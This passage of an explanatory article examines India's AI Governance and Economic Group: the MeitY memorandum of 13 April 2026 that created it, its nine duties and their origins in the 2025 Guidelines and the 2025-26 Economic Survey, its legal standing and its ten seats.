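# India's AI Governance and Economic Group: its members and its mandate

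## What kind of body is the AI Governance and Economic Group?

The AI Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG) is a committee of ministers and senior officials that coordinates the Indian government's policy on artificial intelligence. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) set it up by a memorandum dated 13 April 2026 and announced it on 16 April. Ashwini Vaishnaw, the minister for electronics and IT, chairs it, and Jitin Prasada, the junior minister in the same ministry, is vice-chair. MeitY wants the group to align the work of ministries and regulators on AI, hold companies to existing law, oversee issues that affect several sectors, and plan for AI's effects on jobs.

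The group's founding text, MeitY's *Constitution of AI Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG)* (2026), is a two-page office memorandum containing a table of ten seats, a list of nine duties, a line of approval, a signature and a list of people who received copies. In an official statement on 16 April, reported by the news agency PTI in Rediff's *India Forms AI Governance Body Led by Ashwini Vaishnaw*, the government called the group the "apex inter-ministerial body" for AI governance and said a Technology and Policy Expert Committee (TPEC) would support it. Neither the word "apex" nor the expert committee appears in the memorandum. IAPP, the privacy professionals' association, described the group in *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region* as India's first formal top-level body for coordinating AI policy across government. That is a fair account of the group's novelty and its members' seniority,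 but its powers depend on how the Indian government divides authority and on what an office memorandum can do.

### Ministers, Secretaries and regulators

Executive power in India formally belongs to the President, who acts on the advice of a Council of Ministers under the Prime Minister. The senior ministers form the Cabinet, which shapes overall policy. Ministries and departments under the Cabinet carry out the work of government. Some ministries contain several departments; the Department of Economic Affairs, for example, is part of the finance ministry.

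In India, a Secretary is the civil servant who heads the administration of a ministry or department and is the principal adviser to its minister, the politician in charge. The *Central Secretariat Manual of Office Procedure* (2022), the government's office rulebook from the Department of Administrative Reforms and Public Grievances (DARPG), sets out the ranks below Secretary. Special, Additional and Joint Secretaries run the wings of a department, Directors and Deputy Secretaries run the divisions within a wing, and Under Secretaries run the branches within a division. A Deputy Secretary is therefore a division head several ranks below the Secretary, not the Secretary's second-in-command.

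Under the Cabinet Secretariat's *Government of India (Allocation of Business) Rules, 1961*, each department has its own list of subjects, and the President, on the Prime Minister's advice, puts one or more departments under each minister. Vaishnaw, for example, also holds railways and information and broadcasting. The Cabinet Secretariat's *Government of India (Transaction of Business) Rules, 1961* lets a minister settle the business of his or her own department, but when a case concerns more than one department, nobody may take a decision until all of them agree or the Cabinet rules on it. A case concerns more than one department whenever a decision in one is likely to affect the business of another.

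AI fits badly into a system that gives each ministry its own list of subjects. Health authorities deal with software that reads medical scans, financial authorities deal with software that scores loan applicants, and both kinds of software may raise questions for MeitY. IndiaAI's *Government of India Constitutes AI Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG)*, an article on the government's AI portal, names healthcare, finance, education, telecommunications and national security as fields where AI has become basic.

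Many of these fields also have a sectoral regulator, a body that regulates one field, often with powers granted by an Act of Parliament. The Reserve Bank of India regulates banking, the Telecom Regulatory Authority of India (TRAI) telecoms, and the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI) the securities markets. Some of these regulators have started to make their own AI policy. The Reserve Bank of India's *FREE-AI Committee Report* (2025) proposed a framework for AI in finance in August 2025, three months before MeitY published its national framework, the *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025).

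MeitY kept this arrangement in those Guidelines. According to Mondaq's *India Artificial Intelligence Governance Guidelines*, the ministry took its seven principles from the Reserve Bank committee's work and relied on existing statutes and sectoral regulators instead of proposing one new AI law. This makes coordination necessary, because each regulator keeps its own field and Act. The arrangement may not last. According to EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026), Vaishnaw told a conference in Delhi on 23 October 2026 that AI's risks now warrant a law, but at that point the government had only announced a consultation.

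### What an office memorandum is

An office memorandum is a written instruction that a ministry uses inside the government. DARPG describes it as the usual form for communicating decisions to other departments, asking for or supplying information, and addressing a ministry's own employees. Officials write it in the third person, without "Dear Sir" or "Yours faithfully". It differs from more authoritative instruments of Indian government in who makes it and what it can change.

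| Instrument | Who makes it | How | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act | Parliament | The Cabinet approves a bill, Parliament passes it and the President assents | Law |
| Statutory rule or regulation | A ministry or public body to which an Act gives the power | The maker publishes it in the Gazette of India, the official journal | Force of law, within the limits of the Act |
| Cabinet decision | The Cabinet or one of its committees | A ministry consults the other departments concerned and submits the case | Settles government policy and disputes between departments; does not by itself change the law |
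| Office memorandum | A ministry | An officer signs it on higher authority and circulates it | Instructs officials; gives way to Acts and statutory rules |

Indian courts give office memorandums limited legal force. In a case about civil service promotions, the Supreme Court of India treated one as "valid and binding on all concerned" so long as nothing in the formal service rules contradicted it. According to a case summary on Indian Kanoon, an online library of judgments, legislation ranks first, then rules, then executive instructions. The Supreme Court of India (1989) applied the same principle to a 1962 home ministry memorandum, holding that such an instruction may fill a gap in a statutory rule but may not replace the rule.

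A dispute over doctors' promotions shows how the Supreme Court treated a government memorandum that conflicted with statutory regulations. A health ministry memorandum of October 2008 let assistant professors of medicine in central government service become associate professors after two years. The Employees' State Insurance Corporation, a public body that runs under an Act of 1948, had its own regulations, which from 2015 required five years. Doctors at its hospital in Bengaluru claimed promotion after two years, and a tribunal and the Karnataka High Court sided with them. The Corporation appealed to the Supreme Court. Justice D. Y. Chandrachud's judgment, *The Employees' State Insurance Corporation Versus Union of India & Ors* (2022), explained that the regulations had the force of enacted law because the 1948 Act empowers the Corporation to make them, the Corporation publishes them in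 the Gazette, and the government lays them before both Houses of Parliament, which can change or annul them. According to the legal publisher SCC Online, the court applied the principle that statutory regulations prevail over a memorandum that conflicts with them.

All of these disputes concerned public employees, and none tested a ministry's memorandum to private companies, but the ranking they rest on applies generally. MeitY could validly use a memorandum to create a committee and assign work to officials, but any legal powers the committee held over a regulator or company would have to come from an Act.

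### The memorandum of 13 April 2026

MeitY's memorandum follows the government's standard template. Its file number is ET/9/2023-ET-(Part I), in which "2023" is probably the year officials opened the file. The memorandum begins in the prescribed third person, with "The undersigned is directed to convey" the group's constitution. Ashma Gandhi, a Deputy Secretary, signed it. It "issues with the approval of" the minister for electronics and IT, Vaishnaw, who also chairs the group.

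That was proper, since a minister may decide his own department's business, but it means the group's authority comes from one ministry. MeitY cited no Act, article of the Constitution, or decision of the Cabinet or the Prime Minister. Other departments may well have agreed beforehand, as the Cabinet Secretariat's rules would have required if MeitY had treated the matter as shared, but the memorandum does not record any such agreement.

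The AIGEG is an inter-ministerial committee that one ministry convened, not a Group of Ministers, which is a better-known kind of Indian committee. Under the same rules, only the Cabinet, one of its standing committees or the Prime Minister can appoint a Group of Ministers, and they can authorise it to decide the matters they refer to it. The AIGEG includes two ministers, but its founding document records only the IT minister's approval.

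MeitY also chose a modest form of document, the office memorandum. For public announcements of important policy decisions, DARPG prescribes a resolution, which the government publishes in the Gazette. DARPG's examples include the appointment of "committees or commissions of enquiry". The AIGEG is not quite an enquiry body, so MeitY was probably free to choose. The founding text is therefore internal correspondence, and the public heard of the group through a press statement. Copies went to the chair and members, the private offices of the two IT ministers and of MeitY's Secretary, one other MeitY officer and a reference file. No regulator is on that list. Under the manual, ministries may not send office memorandums to statutory authorities such as TRAI or SEBI and must write them a letter instead.

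### The nine duties

The memorandum lists the group's duties, its "terms of reference", as nine bullet points. In the same order, with numbers added, they are:

1. Coordinate policy across ministries, departments and sectoral regulators, and oversee issues that cut across sectors.
2. Review existing mechanisms and issue guidelines to make sure that firms answer for complying with local laws.
3. Oversee national initiatives on AI governance in the public and private sectors.
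4. Promote responsible innovation and beneficial uses of AI in key sectors.
5. Study AI's emerging risks, gaps in regulation and the need to amend laws.
6. Develop and oversee India's position and strategy on AI governance.
7. Draw up, with industry and others, a roadmap for AI deployment over the next decade, covering which jobs AI will affect, where the effects will concentrate, and how far AI will replace or assist workers.
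8. Sort uses of AI into categories such as "deploy", "pilot" and "defer", according to the state of data, skills, law and the labour market's capacity to adjust.
9. Assess AI's effects on the labour market in advance, and prepare mitigation and transition plans that allow for informal work, varied skills and regional differences.

Duties 1 to 6 concern the governing of AI and duties 7 to 9 concern work and the economy, which explains the two parts of the group's name. The duties are worded mostly as overseeing and planning. Only duty 2 expressly has the group issue anything, in this case guidelines. No duty lets it license a product, fine a company or overrule a regulator. Duty 5 ends in a study, and if that study recommended a new law, the responsible ministry would still have to consult the Ministry of Law, win the Cabinet's approval and take a bill through Parliament.

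### What the two pages leave out

The memorandum does not describe how the group operates. MeitY gave it no budget or staff. MeitY's Secretary is the "member convener", the member who calls the group together, so MeitY officials presumably prepare the group's papers. The group could have its own posts only if the finance ministry agreed first, as it must for any order on the number or grade of government posts.

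MeitY also did not set a quorum, a voting rule or how often the group must meet. The lack of a voting rule may matter less than it seems, because a majority decision would still need the concurrence of every department it affects. The lack of a timetable matters more, because the only duty that mentions a period of time is duty 7, and its roadmap covers a decade but has no deadline for completion.

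The memorandum creates no duty to report to Parliament. Members of the lower house can still question Vaishnaw about the group, as they can about anything else in his charge, because the Council of Ministers is collectively responsible to that house. But they are not guaranteed a text from the group, whereas the 1948 Act guarantees them one when the Employees' State Insurance Corporation makes a regulation.

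MeitY did not provide for publishing minutes either. Some record of the meetings should exist, because DARPG requires officials to write up inter-departmental meetings at once, with the conclusions and the department responsible for acting on each. Officials must then circulate the record within government to the departments concerned.

The group has no end date. DARPG's specimen announcement for a new commission leaves a blank for the commission's reporting deadline, but MeitY's memorandum sets none, which suggests that the ministry intended a standing body. Even so, a later IT minister could presumably change the group's members or duties, or wind it up, with another two-page memorandum.

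## Which proposals led to it?

The AIGEG combines two bodies that different parts of the government had proposed. In November 2025, MeitY's Guidelines recommended an AI Governance Group (AIGG) so that ministries and regulators would work from one AI policy. In January 2026, in the Economic Survey 2025-26's *Evolution of the AI Ecosystem in India*, the finance ministry's economists proposed an AI Economic Council to keep the spread of AI in step with jobs and skills. MeitY copied duties 1 to 6 from the Guidelines and adapted duties 7 to 9 from the Survey.

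### The AI Governance Group

In 2023 the government set up an advisory group on AI under the Principal Scientific Adviser, its senior adviser on science and technology. According to IndiaAI, the group was to develop an India-specific regulatory framework for AI, and its members represented several ministries. USISPF's *Brifer on MeitYs Report on AI Governance Guidelines* (2025), a briefing from the US-India Strategic Partnership Forum, gives the group's founding date as 9 November 2023. The Centre for Internet & Society (CIS), an Indian research organisation, gives that date for a subcommittee on AI governance instead. MeitY says the advisory group created the subcommittee after "extensive deliberations", so the date is more likely that of the advisory group.

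Balaraman Ravindran, who heads the department of data science and AI at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, led the subcommittee. MeitY published its draft report for comment in early January 2025. According to Storyboard18's *MeitY releases AI governance guidelines report*, the subcommittee wanted a permanent Inter-Ministerial AI Coordination Committee. MeitY and the Principal Scientific Adviser would together create this early version of the AIGG. MeitY would also house a technical secretariat to advise the committee, run a database of AI incidents and seek voluntary commitments from industry. According to CIS, the subcommittee advised against making either body a statutory authority at that stage, because that needed more study of gaps and unintended effects. Fifteen months later, MeitY set up the AIGG by memorandum, which was consistent with that advice.

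MeitY kept the consultation open until 27 February 2025, a month longer than it first announced, and received more than 2,500 submissions from government bodies, universities, think tanks, companies and individuals. CIS questioned the draft's assumption that coordination inside government would be enough to manage AI's risks. It pointed out that a credit-scoring tool and a diagnostic tool may both make predictions, but they cause different harms and need different tests. CIS also warned that bringing industry experts into the secretariat risked regulatory capture, in which an industry gains undue influence over its own regulation. It suggested capping their share of the posts and disclosing their affiliations in full.

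In July 2025 MeitY appointed an eleven-member committee to review the submissions and write the final text. Ravindran chaired it, and its members included Debjani Ghosh and Sharad Sharma, who had also served on the subcommittee. Most of the others worked for MeitY or its IndiaAI programme. None came from the finance or labour ministries, which may partly explain why the committee gave the AIGG no task on employment. It left research on AI's effects on labour, along with topics such as privacy and competition, to the AI Safety Institute, a technical body under the IndiaAI programme. Ajay Kumar Sood, the Principal Scientific Adviser, unveiled the finished Guidelines, according to Digital India's *MeitY Unveils India AI Governance Guidelines under IndiaAI Mission*.

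The drafting committee wanted a coordinating body because AI cuts across sectors, regulators have limited capacity, and India has no single regulator for emerging technologies. In a February 2026 explainer, the Press Information Bureau, the government's press agency, similarly described responsibility for AI as divided among several agencies.

The committee proposed the AIGG, a small, permanent body that the Principal Scientific Adviser would chair. Its overall purpose would be to develop and oversee India's position and strategy on AI governance. Its five functions, from coordinating policy to studying risks and gaps in the law, later became duties 1 to 5 of the AIGEG. Regulators would remain responsible for their own sectors. In finance, for example, the finance ministry and the Reserve Bank would apply the framework.

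The committee also assigned the AIGG one specific problem, deepfakes. With help from TPEC, the AIGG would examine content authentication, or ways to tell whether AI made or altered content. It would then issue guidelines and, if necessary, recommend new legal measures to MeitY.

### The AI Economic Council

The Chief Economic Adviser oversees the Economic Survey, the finance ministry's annual report on the economy. The government tabled the 2025-26 edition in Parliament on 29 January 2026, twelve weeks after MeitY published the Guidelines.

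The Survey's case for a council starts with firms' incentives. AI raises the productivity of capital relative to labour, particularly in white-collar services, so a firm that wants to cut costs has reason to replace workers in some tasks, mostly in the lower-value parts of the service sector. The Survey also warns that foreign firms that once sent work to India's IT industry may no longer need to.

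The economists argued that this creates a dilemma for a country with abundant labour. If firms adopt AI too fast, workers may lose jobs faster than they can find new ones. If the government delays AI to protect jobs, firms may get stuck at low productivity. The economists assumed that India would adopt AI and that the question was how fast.

The economists acknowledged that the evidence on job losses was still thin. They cited studies from the United States and Denmark that had found little harm to workers, and ran their own test on American data from March 2016 to July 2025. They related employment in professional, business and information services to national output, wages, prices and interest rates, and checked whether the relationship changed after December 2022, when generative AI tools became prominent. After that date, a given rise in output came with a smaller rise in the sector's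 employment. They found almost no such change in the rest of the private sector.

The economists did not claim that AI caused the shift, and a single cut-off date cannot rule out other causes specific to those industries. They expected India's services economy to follow a similar path with a lag, but the result is a better reason for caution than for any forecast about India.

One of the council's most urgent tasks would be to "calibrate the pace of AI adoption". It would work with private firms on a ten-year roadmap covering which kinds of jobs AI would affect, where displacement would be concentrated, and how many jobs would be automated or augmented. The government could use the roadmap to plan education and reduce the harm from displacement. To track how fast AI was spreading, the economists wanted rules requiring product registration and transparency reports. They also wanted the council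 to protect people's ability to think for themselves, and cited studies from MIT and Microsoft that linked reliance on AI for writing to weaker critical thinking.

They set out five principles for the council:

1. Human primacy and economic purpose. Every major AI deployment or policy proposal must show a credible route to a net social and economic benefit.
2. Labour-market sensitivity. AI policy must allow for India's informal work, varied skills, regional differences and limited safety nets. This requires assessing the effects on labour beforehand, with plans for mitigation and transition.
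3. Sequencing over speed. Adoption should proceed in phases, as institutions and skills become ready. The council "may be empowered" to sort uses of AI into "deploy now", "pilot" and "defer".
4. Co-evolution of technology and human capital. Plans for education, vocational training, reskilling and the recognition of qualifications must advance alongside AI.
5. Public-interest safeguards. The government must set strict limits on surveillance misuse, worker monitoring, algorithmic discrimination and opaque decisions.

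On the day the Survey appeared, Agarwal (2026) reported in *Eco Survey suggests AI Economic Council for India* that the council would "work separately from other AI governance bodies". The chapter supports this in narrower wording. The economists described the council as "separate from the Governance Council", a name they used nowhere else in the chapter. They almost certainly meant MeitY's proposed AIGG, which they had just praised as part of a strong foundation for light, risk-weighted governance. Elsewhere they assigned "the governance body" its own work on protecting whistle-blowers.

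The economists wanted the two bodies to exist side by side. They gave little explanation, saying only that the council should follow moral imperatives as well as a technological one. They named no chair, members or legal basis for the council.

### Where each duty comes from

The memorandum's nine duties divide cleanly between the two proposals.

| Duty | Origin | Change in wording | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|
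| 1. Coordinate policy | Guidelines, AIGG function | None | Description of the body as small, permanent and "decision-making" |
| 2. Issue guidelines on firms' compliance | Guidelines, AIGG function | None | Separate guidelines on content authentication |
| 3. Oversee national initiatives | Guidelines, AIGG function | None | Nothing |
| 4. Promote responsible innovation | Guidelines, AIGG function | None | Nothing |
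| 5. Study risks and legal gaps | Guidelines, AIGG function | None | Specific review of the law on deepfakes |
| 6. Develop India's position and strategy | Guidelines, the AIGG's overall purpose | None, but now one duty among nine | Nothing |
| 7. Draw up a ten-year roadmap | Survey, passage on the pace of adoption | "Private sector firms" became "industry and other stakeholders"; "displacement" became "impacts" | Task of calibrating the pace of adoption |
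| 8. Sort uses of AI | Survey, sequencing principle | "May be empowered to classify" became "classify"; "deploy now" became "deploy" | Rule that adoption should proceed in phases |
| 9. Assess effects on the labour market | Survey, labour-market principle | "Skill heterogeneity" became "skill diversity" | "Limited safety nets" |

MeitY kept nearly everything important from the Guidelines in its memorandum. The memorandum does not mention deepfakes, but duties 2 and 5 are broad enough to cover them.

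MeitY dropped more of the Survey's proposal. In duty 7, it kept the roadmap but not the reason for it, which was to control how fast AI spreads. "Impacts" is also a more neutral word than "displacement", since an impact on jobs can be good or bad. However, the memorandum has the group consult more widely than the Survey proposed, because "other stakeholders" could include trade unions or researchers.

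MeitY made duty 8 firmer than the original by requiring the group to classify uses of AI, whereas the economists only suggested that the council might have the power to do so. But it also weakened the duty by removing the word "empowered" and attaching no consequence to a "defer" label. Duty 9 leaves out the original's reference to limited safety nets, which matters because a worker who loses a job to AI is worse off where there is little public support. The group could still take this into account, but the memorandum does not require it to.

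Three of the Survey's five principles have no matching duty in the memorandum: human primacy, the co-evolution of technology and skills, and the public-interest safeguards. The transition plans in duty 9 could include some retraining, and duty 5 could lead the group to study algorithmic discrimination. The memorandum has no equivalent to the requirement that every major deployment show a net benefit.

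### One group or two?

The merger became public late. The Press Information Bureau's explainer of 15 February 2026, published more than two weeks after the Survey, still described only the AIGG. By April, the official position was that the AIGEG gave formal effect to both sets of recommendations, according to *India establishes AI Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG) for unified national strategy*, an entry on the government information portal Vikaspedia. IndiaAI's article on the group also cites both documents but does not explain why the economists' separate council became part of MeitY's group.

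IndiaAI made a general case for a central forum. It expected the group to make policy more coherent, coordination faster and decisions clearer, while regulators kept responsibility for their own fields. These reasons support having one body coordinate AI governance, but they do not show that the same body should also plan for jobs.

The wording of the duties suggests a better argument for the merger. Duty 8 requires the group to consider whether the law is ready before labelling a use of AI "deploy" or "defer", and duty 5 requires it to study gaps in the law. A separate economic council would have needed the AIGG's legal findings before it could classify many uses, and the two bodies could have given ministries conflicting advice. The two proposals were also broadly compatible. Both left oversight with existing regulators, and the Survey's economists wanted India to build coordination first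 and add binding rules last.

The main argument for keeping the bodies apart is that the group must both promote AI and decide where to hold it back. Neither proposal makes this argument outright, but their texts show the tension. Duty 4 asks the group to promote AI in key sectors, and duty 8 may require it to defer some of the same uses. MeitY, which chairs and convenes the group, is responsible for promoting AI adoption under its own Guidelines. Those Guidelines include the principle "Innovation over Restraint", while the Survey favours "Sequencing over Speed". A council outside MeitY could have argued for delay without working against its own ministry's main task.

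CIS had raised a related concern about the January 2025 draft. It argued that if MeitY housed the technical secretariat, its officials would need safeguards for their independence. CIS was writing about a different body, more than a year before the merger, but the concern applies at least as strongly to a group that the IT minister chairs.

A retired senior civil servant proposed another kind of separation in ThePrint's *India's AI group is a coordination committee* (2026). A higher council, chaired by the Prime Minister, would set national strategy and settle disputes between ministries, while the AIGEG would carry out the council's decisions and monitor the results. The article wrongly describes the group's convener as a "Joint Secretary-level official", when the memorandum gives that role to MeitY's Secretary. Its main objection still holds. The group cannot compel other ministries to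 change their training programmes, so the article calls the group's duties on jobs "aspirations".

That objection also weakens the case for the Survey's separate council. A second council could have slowed the spread of AI only if it had the power to make ministries or companies wait, and the economists did not specify its powers. Without that power, it might have been more independent than the AIGEG but easier to ignore. Merging the two bodies was therefore a reasonable choice. The more serious problem is that MeitY did not say which aim should prevail when promoting AI conflicts with protecting jobs. In their human-primacy principle, the economists had put human welfare and economic inclusion ahead of AI adoption. MeitY left the principle out, so the group will have to settle such conflicts case by case, under a minister whose ministry exists partly to promote AI.

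## Who sits on the group?

MeitY assigned the group's ten seats to offices without naming the people who held them. When a Secretary or adviser changes jobs, the successor takes the seat, and MeitY does not need to issue a new memorandum. By December 2026 this had happened at NITI Aayog, the government's policy think tank, and at the Department of Science and Technology.

| Seat | Role in the group | Holder in April 2026 | Change by December 2026 |
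|---|---|---|---|
| Minister for Electronics and IT | Chair | Ashwini Vaishnaw | None known |
| Minister of State for Electronics and IT | Vice-chair | Jitin Prasada | None known |
| Principal Scientific Adviser | Member | Ajay Kumar Sood | None known |
| Chief Economic Adviser | Member | V. Anantha Nageswaran | None known |
| Chief executive (CEO), NITI Aayog | Member | Nidhi Chhibber, alongside another post | Anurag Jain, from 17 August |
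| Secretary, Department of Telecommunications | Member | Amit Agrawal | None known |
| Secretary, Department of Economic Affairs | Member | Anuradha Thakur | None known |
| Secretary, Department of Science and Technology | Member | Abhay Karandikar | Umesh Waghmare, appointed 1 July |
| Representative of the National Security Council Secretariat | Member | Not public | Not public |
| Secretary, MeitY | Member convener | S. Krishnan | None; in office on 4 December |

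The evidence is stronger for some of the unchanged seats than for others. Krishnan spoke as MeitY's Secretary in early December, according to IANS's *India must move early on physical AI, robotics to build deep-tech edge* (2026). The Office of the Principal Scientific Adviser's *Directory* still listed Sood in July, and Thakur was in post in June. A change of ministers was still speculation on 19 November, according to the Hindi-language newspaper Patrika, so Vaishnaw and Prasada had probably kept their posts.

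### MeitY's three seats

The chair, the vice-chair and the convener all come from MeitY. According to SEMICON India's *S Krishnan*, the ministry's mission includes internet governance, a secure cyberspace, and the promotion of electronics and semiconductor manufacturing, the IT industry and digital services. MeitY therefore both promotes the technology industry and helps make its rules.

Vaishnaw's position on AI law has changed since the group began. On 8 October he promised to publish a consultation paper within a month, but it had not appeared by 6 December. The ministry attributed the delay to developments in advanced AI models (Hindustan Times, *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed*, 2026).

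Vaishnaw's two other portfolios widen the range of commitments he can make. The railways ministry runs the national rail network and employs more than a million people, so he has a direct interest in how a large public employer adopts AI and what happens to staff whose work changes. The Ministry of Information and Broadcasting deals with television, film and digital news publishers, and AI-generated video affects all three.

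Vaishnaw heads the two ministries that deal with deepfakes on platforms and in the news media, so he can settle disagreements between them without going to the Cabinet. This speeds up decisions but removes a check. In April 2026 the government was considering changes to its internet rules that would require labels on AI-generated video to stay visible throughout. Vaishnaw was responsible for both the draft changes and the government's dealings with the press. IAPP reported that press bodies, including the Editors Guild of India, wanted the draft withdrawn because they saw it as a threat to press freedom.

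MeitY gave the chair to the IT minister, so the railways and broadcasting ministries are linked to the group only because Vaishnaw also heads them. If the Prime Minister gave either ministry to someone else, it would lose that link.

Prasada is also Minister of State, or junior minister, in the Ministry of Commerce and Industry, according to the official announcement in The Manufacturing Frontier's *Government Constitutes AI Governance and Economic Group*. The ministry negotiates trade agreements, which often contain rules on data and software. Its industry department also handles copyright, and in December 2025 it published a working paper proposing that AI developers pay royalties for training on copyrighted works. Prasada can tell the group what the commerce ministry is planning, but he cannot commit the ministry on his own because a senior minister heads it.

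Krishnan, the convener, has been MeitY's Secretary since 11 September 2023, so he headed the ministry's administration while it prepared the Guidelines and the memorandum. He also chairs TPEC, the expert committee that advises the group.

His recent public work on AI has mostly promoted its adoption. On 31 October he launched a handbook on sharing data for AI training while protecting privacy (Hindustan Times, *Govt rolls out data-sharing framework to boost AI training while protecting privacy*, 2026). In his December speech he urged India to move early on robotics and develop its own products. As convener, he would presumably also have to put proposals to defer some uses of AI on the group's agenda.

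### The three other departments

The Secretaries of Telecommunications, Economic Affairs, and Science and Technology each run a department with its own legal powers or money, and each serves a minister who has no seat on the group. They can explain what their departments could do and carry out what their ministers approve, but they would need to consult those ministers first on important matters.

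The Department of Telecommunications belongs to the Ministry of Communications. It promotes, develops and regulates the telecoms sector, according to PRS Legislative Research, an Indian research organisation, and oversees state-owned companies such as the operator BSNL. Its seat on the group does not extend to TRAI, the separate telecoms regulator. The department has used an AI system called ASTR for enforcement, applying facial recognition to mobile subscribers' photographs to find people who have obtained many connections under different names.

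The Telecom Secretary also chairs the Digital Communications Commission. According to the Department of Telecommunications (2025), the government created the Commission by a resolution in 1989, under the name Telecom Commission, and gave it administrative and financial powers. Its four full-time members rank as Secretaries in the telecoms department, and its four part-time members are Secretaries from other departments. Both the Commission and the AIGEG bring senior officials together, but the Commission can also exercise some of the government's own powers over telecoms, while MeitY's memorandum gives the AIGEG no comparable powers.

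Agrawal took over the telecoms department on 1 January 2026. He had earlier been an Additional Secretary in MeitY and run UIDAI, the authority behind India's biometric identity system, according to *Shri Amit Agrawal, takes charge as Secretary, Department of Telecommunications*, a notice from BSNLEU, a union of BSNL employees. His experience should help the two departments work together, though it also means that one of the members from outside MeitY used to work there.

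Of the departments represented on the group, the Department of Economic Affairs is the most closely connected to public money. It is one of six departments in the finance ministry, and Outlook Money described Thakur, its Secretary, as the primary architect of the Budget. In June 2026 the government also put her in charge of the Department of Expenditure, as reported in Indian Grapevine's *DEA Secretary Anuradha Thakur Given Additional Charge of Expenditure Department* (2026). An "additional charge" is a post that an official holds alongside a main one, often until the government finds a permanent appointee.

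Thakur's seat matters most for duty 9, which asks for plans to help workers through the transition to AI. The group has no budget to pay for retraining programmes or income support. Thakur could warn the other members early if a plan was unaffordable, or help to get funding for a plan into the next Budget. She could not promise the money herself, because the finance minister presents the Budget and Parliament approves the spending.

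The Department of Science and Technology funds research. Under Karandikar it put into operation the National Quantum Mission, a national research foundation and a research fund of one trillion rupees, according to NITI Aayog's *Prof. Abhay Karandikar*. It has also funded BharatGen, an AI project led from the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay that builds models for Indian languages. The department could pay for research the group needs, such as better tests of AI systems in those languages, but it would also have an interest in the success of the models it funds.

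The Science and Technology Secretary's seat has changed hands more than any other, with three people entitled to it within about three months. Karandikar, an electrical engineer, was Secretary when MeitY signed the memorandum. Less than two weeks later the government named him a full-time member of NITI Aayog, and he left the department on 18 May. He did not keep a place on the group, because NITI Aayog's seat belongs to its chief executive. Rajesh Gokhale, the Secretary of the Department of Biotechnology, then covered the Science and Technology post alongside his own, according to Indian Masterminds, a news site on the civil service. On 1 July the government appointed Waghmare, a physicist who led a research centre in Bengaluru, as ThePrint's *Prof Umesh V Waghmare is new Science and Technology Secretary* reported.

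### The two Advisers and NITI Aayog

The Principal Scientific Adviser advises the Prime Minister and the Cabinet on science, technology and innovation. The office dates from 1999, according to the Indian Institute of Science's *Prof Ajay K Sood appointed as Principal Scientific Adviser*. Ajay Kumar Sood, a physicist, has held it since April 2022 and also chairs the Prime Minister's advisory council on the same subjects, according to IISER Berhampur's *Prof. Ajay Kumar Sood*. He does not run a ministry or administer a regulatory law, so his influence depends mainly on his expertise and his access to the Prime Minister.

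His office was working on AI policy before the group existed. Besides the 2023 advisory group that led to the Guidelines, it produced a series of white papers. IISc lists papers on widening access to AI infrastructure (December 2025), governing AI through both law and technical measures (January 2026) and building Indian foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind many AI products (March 2026).

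Under the Guidelines, Sood would have chaired the AIGG. MeitY made him an ordinary member of the AIGEG and gave the chair to its own minister. There is a reasonable case for this change, since a minister can take a proposal to the Cabinet and answer for it in Parliament, and Secretaries are likely to treat a minister's request as more urgent than an adviser's. But Sood would have been a more neutral chair for disputes involving MeitY, because his office doesn't have to promote the technology industry or compete with other ministries for authority.

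The group includes the Chief Economic Adviser, V. Anantha Nageswaran. He works in the finance ministry, where he advises the government on economic policy and prepares the Economic Survey, according to The Week's *Govt extends tenure of CEA V Anantha Nageswaran till March 2027* (2025). Nageswaran, an academic and former bank executive, has held the post since January 2022. He oversaw the Survey that proposed an AI Economic Council, which makes him the official most closely associated with the idea of pacing AI to protect jobs.

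He has much less control over that idea than he might have had in a separate council. He is one of eight people, counting the ordinary members and the convener, who serve under a chair from another ministry, and he has no programme or budget to carry out duties 7 to 9. His term is due to end on 31 March 2027, less than a year after MeitY created the group. His successor will take over the seat but may not share his views on AI and work.

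The Prime Minister chairs NITI Aayog, formally the National Institution for Transforming India, which replaced the Planning Commission in 2015. The Planning Commission helped decide how much development money each state received, whereas NITI Aayog mainly researches policy, monitors programmes and works with state governments. Its 2018 national strategy for AI, published seven years before MeitY's Guidelines, identified healthcare, agriculture and education among the fields where India should use the technology.

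NITI Aayog's contact with the states could be its most useful contribution. Duty 9 requires transition plans that allow for regional differences, but no state government sits on the group. State governments run many of the schools, hospitals and training institutions where such plans would take effect.

When MeitY set up the group, NITI Aayog had no full-time chief executive. Chhibber, who headed its monitoring and evaluation office, had held the post as an additional charge since February, according to Free Press Journal's *Nidhi Chhibber Gets Additional Charge As NITI Aayog CEO* (2026). Jain replaced her in August. NITI Aayog says he was previously Chief Secretary of Madhya Pradesh, the state's most senior civil servant, and had earlier been Secretary of the commerce ministry's industry department, which handles copyright. The department's copyright work bears directly on AI.

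The rest of NITI Aayog's leadership changed in the same period. In late April the government appointed the economist Ashok Kumar Lahiri as vice-chair and named five full-time members, as News On AIR's *Ashok Kumar Lahiri Appointed NITI Aayog Vice Chairperson; PM Extends Best Wishes* (2026) reported. These appointments could affect the advice Jain brings to the group, because Jain runs the organisation as chief executive but does not set its direction alone.

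### The security seat

The Prime Minister chairs the National Security Council, a forum for security policy. Its Secretariat (NSCS), headed by the National Security Adviser, prepares the Council's advice and coordinates work among the armed forces, intelligence agencies and civilian ministries. In September 2024, a change to the government's business rules also made the NSCS responsible for the overall coordination and strategic direction of cyber security. MeitY, the telecoms department and the home ministry each kept their own part of that field.

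The National Security Council Secretariat has good reason to be on the group. AI systems can find weaknesses in software, and a government that relies on foreign models may worry about losing access to them or exposing its data. The Secretariat could bring classified assessments to discussions of these risks, but it would have to decide how much to share with a committee of economic and scientific officials.

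The NSCS seat is the only one that MeitY did not tie to a particular office. The memorandum lists a "Representative of NSCS", without a rank. The National Security Adviser could attend, or send a deputy or a much more junior official, and the Secretariat could send a different person to each meeting. This is useful if one meeting concerns cyber attacks and the next concerns military uses of AI. But a junior representative would sit with two ministers and several Secretaries, and might have to refer any difficult question back to the Secretariat.

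Neither the defence ministry nor the home ministry is a member, so a single seat also has to cover a wide range of security concerns. Its holder would have to present the views of both ministries and the intelligence agencies, and these bodies may disagree.

### The balance of seats

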